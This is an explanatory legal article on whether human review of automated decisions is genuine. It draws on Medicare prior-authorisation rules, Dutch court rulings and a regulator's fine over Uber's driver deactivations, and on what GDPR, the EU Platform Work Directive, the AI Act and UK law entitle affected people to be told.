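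Federal guidance from February 2024 allows Medicare Advantage insurers to use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay, but not to end a patient's care based on the prediction alone. Standard Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for certain services, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, before patients receive them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay for unnecessary care. Medicare also considers the quality of their work, but they still have a financial interest in the clinician's decision.

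These rules mostly govern who must decide and on what basis, and do much less to determine what the patient learns about the review. A medical director can meet a requirement for a clinician's signature by signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. The California court read the requirement more strictly, but only after journalists had supplied the figures the patients based their case on.

Members of employer plans can ask their insurer for the documents relevant to a refused claim, and ProPublica offers a free tool for making these requests. The file may contain the doctor's note on what she considered. If she signed the refusal as part of a batch, there may be no note, and the patient would need to know when she signed it and how many other claims she signed with it to understand why.

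## Uber drivers: human review the company could not show

No court has decided what the reviewers at Cigna and UnitedHealth did, but Dutch judges have ruled on a similar question about Uber. Uber said that two employees had to agree before it permanently closed a driver's account for fraud. A court in Amsterdam accepted this description in 2021. In 2023, a higher court wanted evidence that the employees had affected the outcome, and Uber could not provide satisfactory evidence for three of the four drivers. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case about deactivations in which it found that no human had taken part.

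### What Uber said its risk team did

Three British drivers and one Portuguese driver sued Uber in October 2020, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). They went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had told each of them that it had deactivated his account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had allegedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

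The accusations included posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and manipulating the app to see which rides paid more before accepting one. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that seriously affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing.

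Uber replied that a program called ERAF used dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. It said internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information for other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) adds that the two employees had to agree.

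Uber's rule that reviewers must be unanimous sounds more careful than the batch signatures at Cigna, but a second reviewer helps much less if he relies on the first. Suppose each reviewer would approve one in five wrong fraud flags. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve one wrong flag in 25. If the second sees the first one's conclusion and goes along with it, the figure stays at one in five. Uber's rule could be met either way.

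In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that there had been "meaningful human intervention". Weeks earlier, in a different case, the court had treated drivers' dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to take the drivers back, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes. Uber had not defended that case, so the court had only the drivers' version. In both cases, the court did little to examine what the risk team had done with a particular driver's file.

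### What the court of appeal wanted to see

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in favour of three of them. Uber described its procedure much as it had before, but the court asked how the employees had influenced the three decisions, and Uber did not explain. The court also saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

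According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, Uber said that one or more people from its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no information on the employees' qualifications, and no examples or figures for cases in which Uber had temporarily blocked drivers, spoken to them, and then closed or restored their accounts because of what they said.

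This evidence would have covered much of what the EDPS and Sterz et al. consider necessary for effective oversight. Qualifications help determine whether the employees could recognise a mistake. Contact with drivers would have given them information the software lacked, and restored accounts would have shown that they had the power to disagree and sometimes used it.

Suppose a driver cancels six trips in one evening because his phone keeps losing its connection. In the trip records, he may look just like someone collecting cancellation fees. An employee who studies the same records for an hour may reach the same wrong conclusion as the software, but she could learn about the phone by calling the driver for two minutes.

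An investigator may have strong evidence of fraud without speaking to anyone, for example if the passenger's account and the driver's account use the same phone and bank card. So the lack of contact does not prove that nobody thought about the case. But Uber could not point to a conversation with any of the three drivers, and it did not supply other evidence to make up for this.

Figures on how often reviewers changed the outcome would have helped Uber. If it had shown that its team cleared 150 of every 1,000 flagged drivers, the court could hardly have called the whole procedure symbolic. A very low number would have been as hard to interpret as the Polish advisers' rare overrides. But these figures could not have shown whether anyone opened the file of a particular driver in the case. To prove that, Uber would have needed something like a dated note of what the employee checked and why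 she thought the driver had committed fraud.

### Who had to prove that the review was real

Dutch civil procedure normally requires the person who relies on a fact to prove it. Applied strictly, this rule would have required the drivers to prove that nobody in Kraków had properly considered their cases. That would have been almost impossible, because they had never been in contact with the team there and Uber held all the records.

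The GDPR also requires an organisation to show that it complies with the law. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, cite the court's case law of 4 April 2023 on the tension between these two rules and raise the question of whether it partly reverses the burden of proof. In practice, the drivers won because they had plausibly argued that the decisions were automated, and Uber's answer was too general to refute this.

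The court therefore did not need to find that the employees had clicked through the cases without reading them. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, says the court found that the reviews were only symbolic, and the drivers' union describes the judgment similarly. WageIndicator says more cautiously that Uber had not shown the reviews were more than symbolic. On this reading, the case is weak evidence of how the Kraków team worked, but much stronger evidence that a company can lose if it mentions a human review it cannot substantiate.

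An approach like the Dutch court's might have helped the three patients who could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims. Under that approach, a company cannot benefit from failing to keep or produce evidence of its reviews.

It can also be unfair to a company. An employee may have investigated a driver thoroughly but written nothing down, and by the time of an appeal she may have left or forgotten the case. The company would then lose even though the review was real. But only the company could have created proof of the review, and a few lines in the file would have been enough. The company also chooses to rely on the review in its defence, so it seems fair for it to bear the risk of poor records.

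### The driver who had been interviewed

The fourth driver lost. Uber stated that someone had interviewed him before it deactivated his account, and he did not dispute this. The court thought this made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really been involved. Uber's message to him had also described the alleged behaviour, so he knew more about the accusation than the other drivers did.

An interview is better evidence of human involvement than an internal protocol, because it gives the driver a chance to explain himself. But an interview does not show that the interviewer had the authority to clear him, or that she listened. She might have read out the accusation, noted his denial and closed the account as planned. To rule this out, the court would have needed to know what he said and what the team did with it.

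Because he lost on this point, he also lost his claim to be told how the software had assessed him. The court held that the right to information about the logic of an automated decision applies only when the decision was made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three linked rulings the court gave that day against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš argues that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and that the person affected still has an interest in knowing how it worked. Metikoš also thinks the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading, and the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for this kind of information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

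Metikoš admits that the court's reading is understandable because the provision is unclear. But under that reading, a company that shows a human took part may owe the driver less information about its software, even if the software gave that person the main reason to suspect the driver. The company could then avoid explaining its fraud rules by holding a short interview.

### Trade secrets

Uber had refused the drivers' requests for information partly because it considered its fraud detection a trade secret. It argued that drivers could use the details to evade the checks and that competitors could copy them. The first worry is reasonable. If the software flags drivers after the fifth cancelled trip in an evening, a dishonest driver who knows this can stop at four.

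As BDK Advokati recounts, the court replied that the relevant GDPR exception applies to the right to a copy of one's data, not to the right to be told about automated decisions. Dutch law allows refusals to protect the rights of others, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Uber had not argued convincingly that it needed to withhold everything, and Metikoš notes that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information.

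The court required Uber to disclose which factors it had taken into account and how much weight they had "on an aggregate level". A driver might learn, for instance, that the number of cancelled trips had counted heavily and their location hardly at all, but would not need to know the exact threshold. This seems a sensible compromise for most drivers, because it tells an innocent driver what to explain without revealing the precise limits a cheat would need. It works less well if the software relies on one simple sign of fraud that anyone could avoid once they knew about it.

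In the linked cases, the court also largely granted drivers' requests for information about how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the likelihood of fraud.

### The ruling on compliance in October 2023

After the appeal, on 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The main account of this ruling comes from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, which supported the drivers. According to the union's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had told the drivers more about the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part.

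Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected this because the court of appeal had already settled the question. According to the union's translation, she wrote that it "may also be the case" that Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. She did not make a finding that it was, but she refused to cap the penalty of €4,000 a day. Uber already owed €584,000, the equivalent of 146 days.

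Uber had told the drivers about the human check instead of the software. Ruth's benefits office did the opposite, listing the factors behind her score and mentioning the reviewer in a single sentence. Neither explanation is enough on its own. A driver who learns that two employees examined "all relevant facts" cannot tell whether they examined the right ones until he knows what the software flagged him for. If it flagged him for cancelled trips and they only checked his identity documents, their review may have been careful but still useless to him.

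### Deactivations without any human

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with other drivers and largely with an earlier stage of Uber's procedure. Its case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has headquarters in the Netherlands. It decided on the fine on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

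The Dutch authority's decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanent deactivations for ratings that stayed low. The French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Unlike the court of appeal, the Dutch authority therefore did not have to judge whether a review was thorough enough to count as human intervention.

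The two cases are largely compatible. When Uber's software suspected fraud, it could temporarily block an account, and the risk team would then decide whether to close it permanently. The authority objected to the automatic block, while the court examined what the team did before a permanent closure. The authority also found that Uber could permanently close accounts for low ratings without human involvement, which Uber disputes.

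The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, as does the Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives 2020 to 2022, perhaps because the French complaint dates from 2020. The dates from the Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, seem safer.

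The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions and profiling (using their data to assess things such as their reliability). A driver whose account is blocked may well assume that someone at Uber looked at his trips and concluded that he was cheating. If he knew that only software had been involved, he could ask for a person to review the case, and he might also realise that the block was unlawful.

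Drivers also met obstacles when they asked Uber for their data. In an earlier decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected that Uber had given drivers guidance notes about their data only in English. It also found that Uber's replies to data requests were not in an easily accessible form. It fined Uber €10 million for these and other transparency failures. A French driver could therefore have received his data and still not understood what had happened to his account.

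### Uber's defence and the 126 drivers

Uber called the new fine disproportionate and said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The European Data Protection Board confirms that Uber has stopped the violations. This matters for current drivers, but a driver who lost his income in 2019 may still have a claim for that loss.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, an updated Reuters report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, includes Uber's more specific replies. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close the accounts of suspended drivers without human review. Uber could suspect fraud when its systems concluded that a driver had taken a detour to raise the fare or had accepted trips without intending to complete them.

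Uber has good reason to act fast on some of these signals. If a driver is stealing from passengers, Uber cannot let him carry on for a week while two employees study his file. But a driver who normally takes home €120 a day loses €600 if a false alarm keeps him off the app for five working days, and restoring his account later does not repay him. A short automatic block would be easier to defend if someone had to review it within hours and Uber paid drivers for the earnings they lost to mistaken blocks.

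Uber's second reply, about permanent closures for fraud, concerns the kind of review that the court of appeal had considered. The reply may be true of the French drivers, but Uber had made much the same claim about three of the drivers in the earlier case and could not show that the review was more than symbolic. To settle the point, Uber would need to produce the records of the French drivers' reviews.

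Uber contradicts the authority on low ratings, saying that it has never automated permanent deactivations. According to The Next Web, Uber told the news site DutchNews that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Journalists' paraphrasing could explain the difference, so it is weak evidence. Records of who closed each account, and what that person looked at beforehand, would be far better evidence than either statement.

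Uber also pointed out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them, which sounds excessive, but the count covers only one year of the period and one ground for deactivation. It excludes drivers whom the software temporarily blocked on suspicion of fraud, probably a much larger group. The authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot check.

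Uber's objection is relevant because the GDPR requires regulators to consider the number of people affected when they set a fine. The authority said it had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling as of 8 October 2026, so the finding that no human took part and the amount of the fine could both still change.

### Compensation for drivers

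The fine does not go to the drivers. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, says it is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The drivers would presumably have to show what they earned before a deactivation and how long it lasted. To do that, they would need the date and time of each deactivation, the reason for it, and the name or role of anyone who reviewed it.

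A separate collective claim concerns pay. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a Dutch foundation alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides, without human involvement, which rides drivers are offered and what they earn from them. It wants to represent drivers in seven countries who have completed a ride since December 2020. Economists working for the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch sample ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary, and no court has ruled on them.

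Human review is a less obvious remedy here. Nobody could sensibly check every fare before a driver accepts a ride, and a driver who earns a little less on each of a thousand rides may never see a decision worth contesting. Reviewers could protect drivers better by examining the results across many of them, which is one of the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

### The Platform Work Directive

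In 2024 the EU adopted a directive on platform work that deals with several of these problems more directly than the GDPR. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies, and its rules on algorithms also cover people who are not employees.

A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This includes temporary suspensions, so a platform could not defend an automatic block by saying that such blocks are usually brief. The worker must also receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The duty to give reasons applies to decisions that software supported as well as those it made. Under a rule like this, the interviewed driver in the Amsterdam case would have been entitled to reasons even though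 a human was involved.

Workers can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person about the facts, circumstances and reasons behind a decision. If they request a review, the platform must send a precise and properly substantiated written reply within two weeks. If it finds that the decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

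The directive also protects the people who oversee the software. They must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. The Polish advisers who feared trouble with their supervisors had no such protection. Even with this ban, a manager might still give the most compliant reviewers the best shifts.

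At least every two years, platforms and workers' representatives must together evaluate how decisions made or supported by the platforms' systems affect workers. The representatives receive the results, and individual workers and national authorities can ask for them. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or shows that decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use.

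These evaluations could provide some of the figures that the court of appeal lacked, such as how often reviewers restored an account after hearing from the driver. But a platform could evaluate the effects of its decisions, as the directive requires, without counting how often its reviewers disagreed with the software. Written reasons can also omit what the reviewer checked, as in "We closed your account because you repeatedly cancelled trips." To find out, the driver would have to ask the contact person or request a review, and then judge whether the reply was specific enough to believe.

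In early October 2026, states still had about two months to comply. A directive normally gives workers no rights against a private company until their state passes a law to implement it, so what drivers can demand from Uber may vary by country, even after the deadline if some governments are late. James Farrar, the general secretary of the British drivers' union, warned in 2023, when the directive was still a proposal, that it would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced the rules. His members will not benefit directly because the UK has left the EU.

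## What the law entitles people to be told

From December 2026, platform workers in the EU should get written reasons when their account is closed, whether a person or a program closed it. Most other people have weaker rights. Those rights usually depend on whether a human took part in the decision, and an organisation that can say one did often has less to explain. Ruth, the benefits claimant, would like to know whether anyone reviewed her case, how they reviewed it and whether they could have changed the result. She may be entitled to one of these facts but not the others.

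### When the GDPR gives a right to information

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. It must then offer safeguards, including the chance for the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

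Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation what it does with their data. If it makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require it to give the same information even if nobody asks.

These rules help Ruth most if nobody opened her file. She could then find out how the model used her payroll record and insist that a person look at her payslip. If the reviewer read the file and reached his own decision, the office can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that it does not have to explain the model to her.

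### A credit score that counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this argument harder to use. A lender had refused a German woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

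If the Court had accepted this last point, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained the score because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at it. The Court avoided this result by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied here on the German court's description of how lenders behave, which was that a poor SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

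The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer signs every refusal. The Court considered how much the score influenced the outcome, not whether someone at the bank had formally approved it.

It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies when one organisation both calculates the score and decides the claim, as Ruth's benefits office does. The Court's case involved three parties, with information divided between two companies, whereas a single office holds all of it. But the Court also worried that organisations could avoid Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step. A single office can do that just as easily as a bank and a credit agency, so the reasoning probably should apply there too.

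Suppose 1,000 claims scored 70 or more last year and reviewers refused 985 of them. Ruth would have a good argument that the office draws strongly on the score. If they had refused only 600, her argument would be much weaker, even if her own reviewer never opened a file. The office could reply that the 985 refusals merely show how accurate the model is. To answer that, Ruth would need to know what reviewers did with the files. She does not have the refusal figures either, unless the office publishes them.

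### What an explanation of the logic must contain

A second case settled what people must be told once the right applies. According to Data Protection Hub, a customer in Austria could not get a mobile phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court held that the company had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the check, or at least had not sufficiently explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

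In February 2025, the Court answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the customer's data to reach a particular result, in a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step achieves this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Ruth, for example, could be told that she would have scored 52 if the payroll figure had matched her form.

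The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access where trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with this requirement. The procedure seems fair to both sides, since the company's competitors learn nothing and the company no longer decides what counts as a secret.

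It would also suit records of human review. The office could show a regulator that its reviewer had confirmed sixty refusals with one click, without revealing the names of the other fifty-nine claimants to Ruth. But the judgment concerns what an organisation does with personal data "by automated means", so Ruth would learn about the model and not about the reviewer, even from a perfect answer.

### How a claim of oversight can remove the right to test it

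Suppose Ruth writes to the office under Article 15 and asks for the logic behind its decision. The office replies that a member of staff made the decision, so it owes her no such information. She suspects that the review was a formality. To show this, she needs to know about the sixty ticks, or about the manager who would not give the reviewer the code. But she can insist on information about an automated decision only if the decision was automated, which is what she is trying to find out. The office has therefore used an unproven claim to refuse a request that might have shown the claim to be false.

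She gets the same reply in all three possible histories, but her legal position differs. If nobody opened the file, the decision was in effect automated, and she has every right the GDPR gives for such decisions. The same is probably true if the reviewer wanted to pay her claim but could not, because his view had no influence on the result. If the reviewer read everything and agreed with the refusal, a narrow reading of Article 15 gives her no right to information about the logic behind the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this reading in the case of the Uber driver who had been interviewed.

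This part of the GDPR therefore never requires organisations to explain a genuine review, because the right to information applies only when no human played a meaningful part in the decision.

The gap also gives organisations a reason to add a minimal human step. An office that openly automates its refusals needs a legal basis, safeguards and an explanation of its model, but if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the office can claim that it needs none of these. It will often get away with this because few claimants can contradict it.

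One way to close the gap is to read Article 15 more broadly. It requires organisations to provide information about the logic "at least in those cases" where a decision is solely automated, which could mean that they sometimes owe it in other cases too. Metikoš argued for this reading after the Uber rulings, and it would entitle Ruth to an explanation of the score whether or not anyone had reviewed it. She would still not learn what the reviewer had done, but knowing that the score depended on the payroll figure would help her ask better questions about the review.

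### Routes that do not depend on automation

The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires organisations to be able to show that they process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. If the office relies on its reviewer to stay outside Article 22, it should be able to produce evidence of the review. Uber lost three drivers' cases because it could not produce such evidence. But those drivers had to sue without knowing what Uber's records contained, and few people would risk a lawsuit over a month's rent support.

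Ruth could instead complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the office's records. She would not have to prove first that the review had failed. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it, so the authority could also act on its own initiative. But this route can be slow. The French Uber drivers waited about six years for a decision.

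A third route is less well known and may be the most useful for a single claimant. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the CJEU held that Article 15 entitles people to know when an organisation consulted their data and for what purpose. They are not normally entitled to know which employee did so, unless they need the name to exercise their rights. This applies whether or not a decision was automated. If the office logs each time someone opens a document, Ruth could ask for the dates, and she might find that nobody opened her March payslip between the day of the score and the day of the refusal.

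Such a log would be strong evidence that the review never took place. But it would look the same for the blocked reviewer and the one who agreed with the refusal, since both opened the payslip. She would need any note the reviewer made to tell which had happened. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU decided that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's comments on a benefits claim look very similar. She could then ask for a copy of the note, as with any other data about her, subject to other people's rights and to national exceptions, such as those for fraud investigations.

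Neither ruling requires the office to write a note or keep a detailed log. If the office's records are poor, a claimant will get a poor answer, and she may not be able to tell whether the office is concealing something.

### The Dutch guidance on both sides of the line

The Dutch data protection authority has tried to explain to organisations what counts as a real review and what obligations they have to people when no such review took place. In July 2025, after a public consultation, it published guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). According to the Dutch government's summary, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), such intervention should make decisions more careful and prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination. A regulator can compare an office's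 reviews with such guidance, but a claimant could do so only if she already knew how the office carried them out.

In April 2026 the authority followed this with draft guidance on the right to an explanation. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should give everybody a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data they may use and roughly how much each factor counts. On request, they should also explain the individual decision, including the person's own data, the weight of each factor in that decision and intermediate results such as scores.

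Under these rules, Ruth would have read on the application form that the office compares declared income with payroll records and that a mismatch counts heavily. After the refusal, she could have asked for her score of 84, the cut-off at 70 and the effect of the March payment. The office would have to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court has found unclear. The office could limit the explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from cheating, but only for a concrete reason. If it did, it would have to tell her so and say why.

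The draft is much more useful to claimants than the letter Ruth received. But it covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). If the office maintains that its reviewer decided the claim, it can disregard the draft.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The authority planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's workshop announcement *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, but no final version appears to have come out by early October. The authority could still narrow the gap by expecting organisations that rely on human involvement to include the facts supporting that claim in their reply. A sentence on which documents the reviewer opened and whether the reviewer could change the result would often be enough.

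In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make full automation easier to justify, so organisations would have somewhat less reason to pretend that a human decided. But the proposal keeps the word "solely", so people would still lose the additional rights as soon as a human was meaningfully involved. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026 without the change to Article 22.

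### Who receives information under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains far more detailed rules on human oversight than the GDPR. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which the Act lists in Annex III. They include systems that help to assess entitlement to public benefits, sort job applicants or judge whether someone is creditworthy. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, information about oversight reaches different people:

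| Provision | Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | What the system can and cannot do, how to interpret its output, and how to override or stop it | The deployer and its reviewers |
| Article 26 | Logs of the system's operation, kept for at least six months | The deployer |
| Article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions | The affected person |
| Article 27 | How the deployer plans to carry out human oversight | The market surveillance authority |
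| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request |

Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that reviewers can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would have addressed several problems in the earlier cases, such as the Polish advisers' lack of training. But neither article gives Ruth a way to find out whether the office has complied in her case.

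Article 27 requires public bodies and certain private deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe the planned oversight in that assessment. Ruth's office might write that a trained employee examines every proposed refusal and can change it. The authority would receive this description, and a summary of the assessment would go into a largely public EU database, where Ruth could look up what the office had promised. Because the description was written before the system made any decisions, it cannot show what happened to her claim.

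The logs come closer to what she needs, though a system may record its outputs but not what the reviewer did with them. The office could also lawfully delete the logs after six months unless another law required it to keep them, and a tribunal might not hear her appeal until eight months have passed.

### Whether Article 86 covers the reviewer's part

Of these provisions, only Article 86 entitles an affected person to an explanation of her own case. According to the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand that the deployer clearly explain the system's role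 and the main elements of the deployer's decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers the ordinary case in which a system recommends something and an employee decides, because it is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement and Article 86 covers the rest. A claimant who cannot tell which kind of decision she received can cite both in one letter.

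But Article 86 does not mention the reviewer, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the office has to explain his part. On a narrow reading, it does not have to. The Act mentions human oversight in Articles 14, 26 and 27, so its drafters could easily have mentioned it here. The main elements of Ruth's decision would be the income limit, the payroll figure and the rule on late payments. The office would answer both parts of her question by giving her these and adding that a model had scored her claim and an employee had taken the score into account.

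On a broader reading, the office cannot explain the role of the system without explaining what the reviewer did with its output. He may have confirmed the refusal without opening the file, in which case the score effectively decided the claim, or he may have examined the payslip and applied the income rule himself, in which case the score only led to the file being sent to him. The sentence "an employee took the score into account" could describe either case, so it does not tell Ruth what role the system played. Recital 171, part of the Act's introductory text, supports this reading. It says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and Ruth cannot decide whether to demand a proper review without knowing whether she has had one.

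The broader reading seems more convincing, at least for facts that determine how much the output mattered, such as whether the reviewer looked at anything besides the score and whether he was free to depart from it. It is harder to read the wording as covering his qualifications, the number of other cases he handled that afternoon or the office's override rate. A claimant might need those facts to test the explanation, but they are not obviously part of the system's role in her case.

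Recital 171 also refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, whereas Article 86 requires only that the deployer decide on the basis of the output. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its wording. If a court nevertheless adopted the stricter test, the office could argue that its reviewer had relied mainly on the payslip. Ruth would again need to know what the reviewer had done before she could demand an explanation.

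### When Article 86 starts to apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The amended wording, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for the AI Act. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III start later, on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections include Articles 14, 26 and 27, so Ruth's office does not have to comply with these articles yet. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the EU did not postpone.

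Read literally, then, Article 86 has applied since August. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that companies would have faced much higher costs. These reasons support the literal reading, because an office can tell a claimant how it used a score without a technical standard.

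A deployer could still object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and therefore also start in December 2027. Until then, it might argue, no Annex III system is legally high-risk and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The objection has some force because the classification rules exempt certain listed systems, such as some that perform only a narrow procedural task. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already exists. The literal reading looks slightly stronger, but no court has had time to settle the matter. People who consult a general timetable may assume that they have to wait. For example, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for the obligations on Annex III systems.

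The Act contains a grace period for high-risk systems that were already in use before a cut-off date. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, organisations may keep using the same type and model without additional obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. If those obligations include the duty to explain, an office that introduced its model years ago and never redesigned it may not have to give claimants an explanation under Article 86. But the 2024 text set a final compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

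### The same test in Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the idea behind Article 22 but replaces the article with four new ones. Its provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A high score that almost always leads to a refusal would therefore count against an organisation, much as it did in SCHUFA.

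People who receive a significant automated decision are entitled to information about it, and to put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of these safeguards applies if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An immigration official who accepts a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool could therefore take a case outside these rules, if his involvement was meaningful. The person affected faces the same difficulty as Ruth in finding out whether it was.

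British law may, however, give organisations less reason to exaggerate a reviewer's role. They no longer need a contract, a law or consent to justify most automated decisions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. If a British organisation admits that its review was a formality, it would often be admitting only that it should have offered the safeguards, whereas in the EU the decision itself may be unlawful.

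In its guidance on AI, written before the Act, the ICO says that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It says a token gesture is not enough. Like the Dutch guidance, this is a standard for organisations to meet and regulators to apply. The Act lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so they could make the standard stricter or looser without a new act of parliament.

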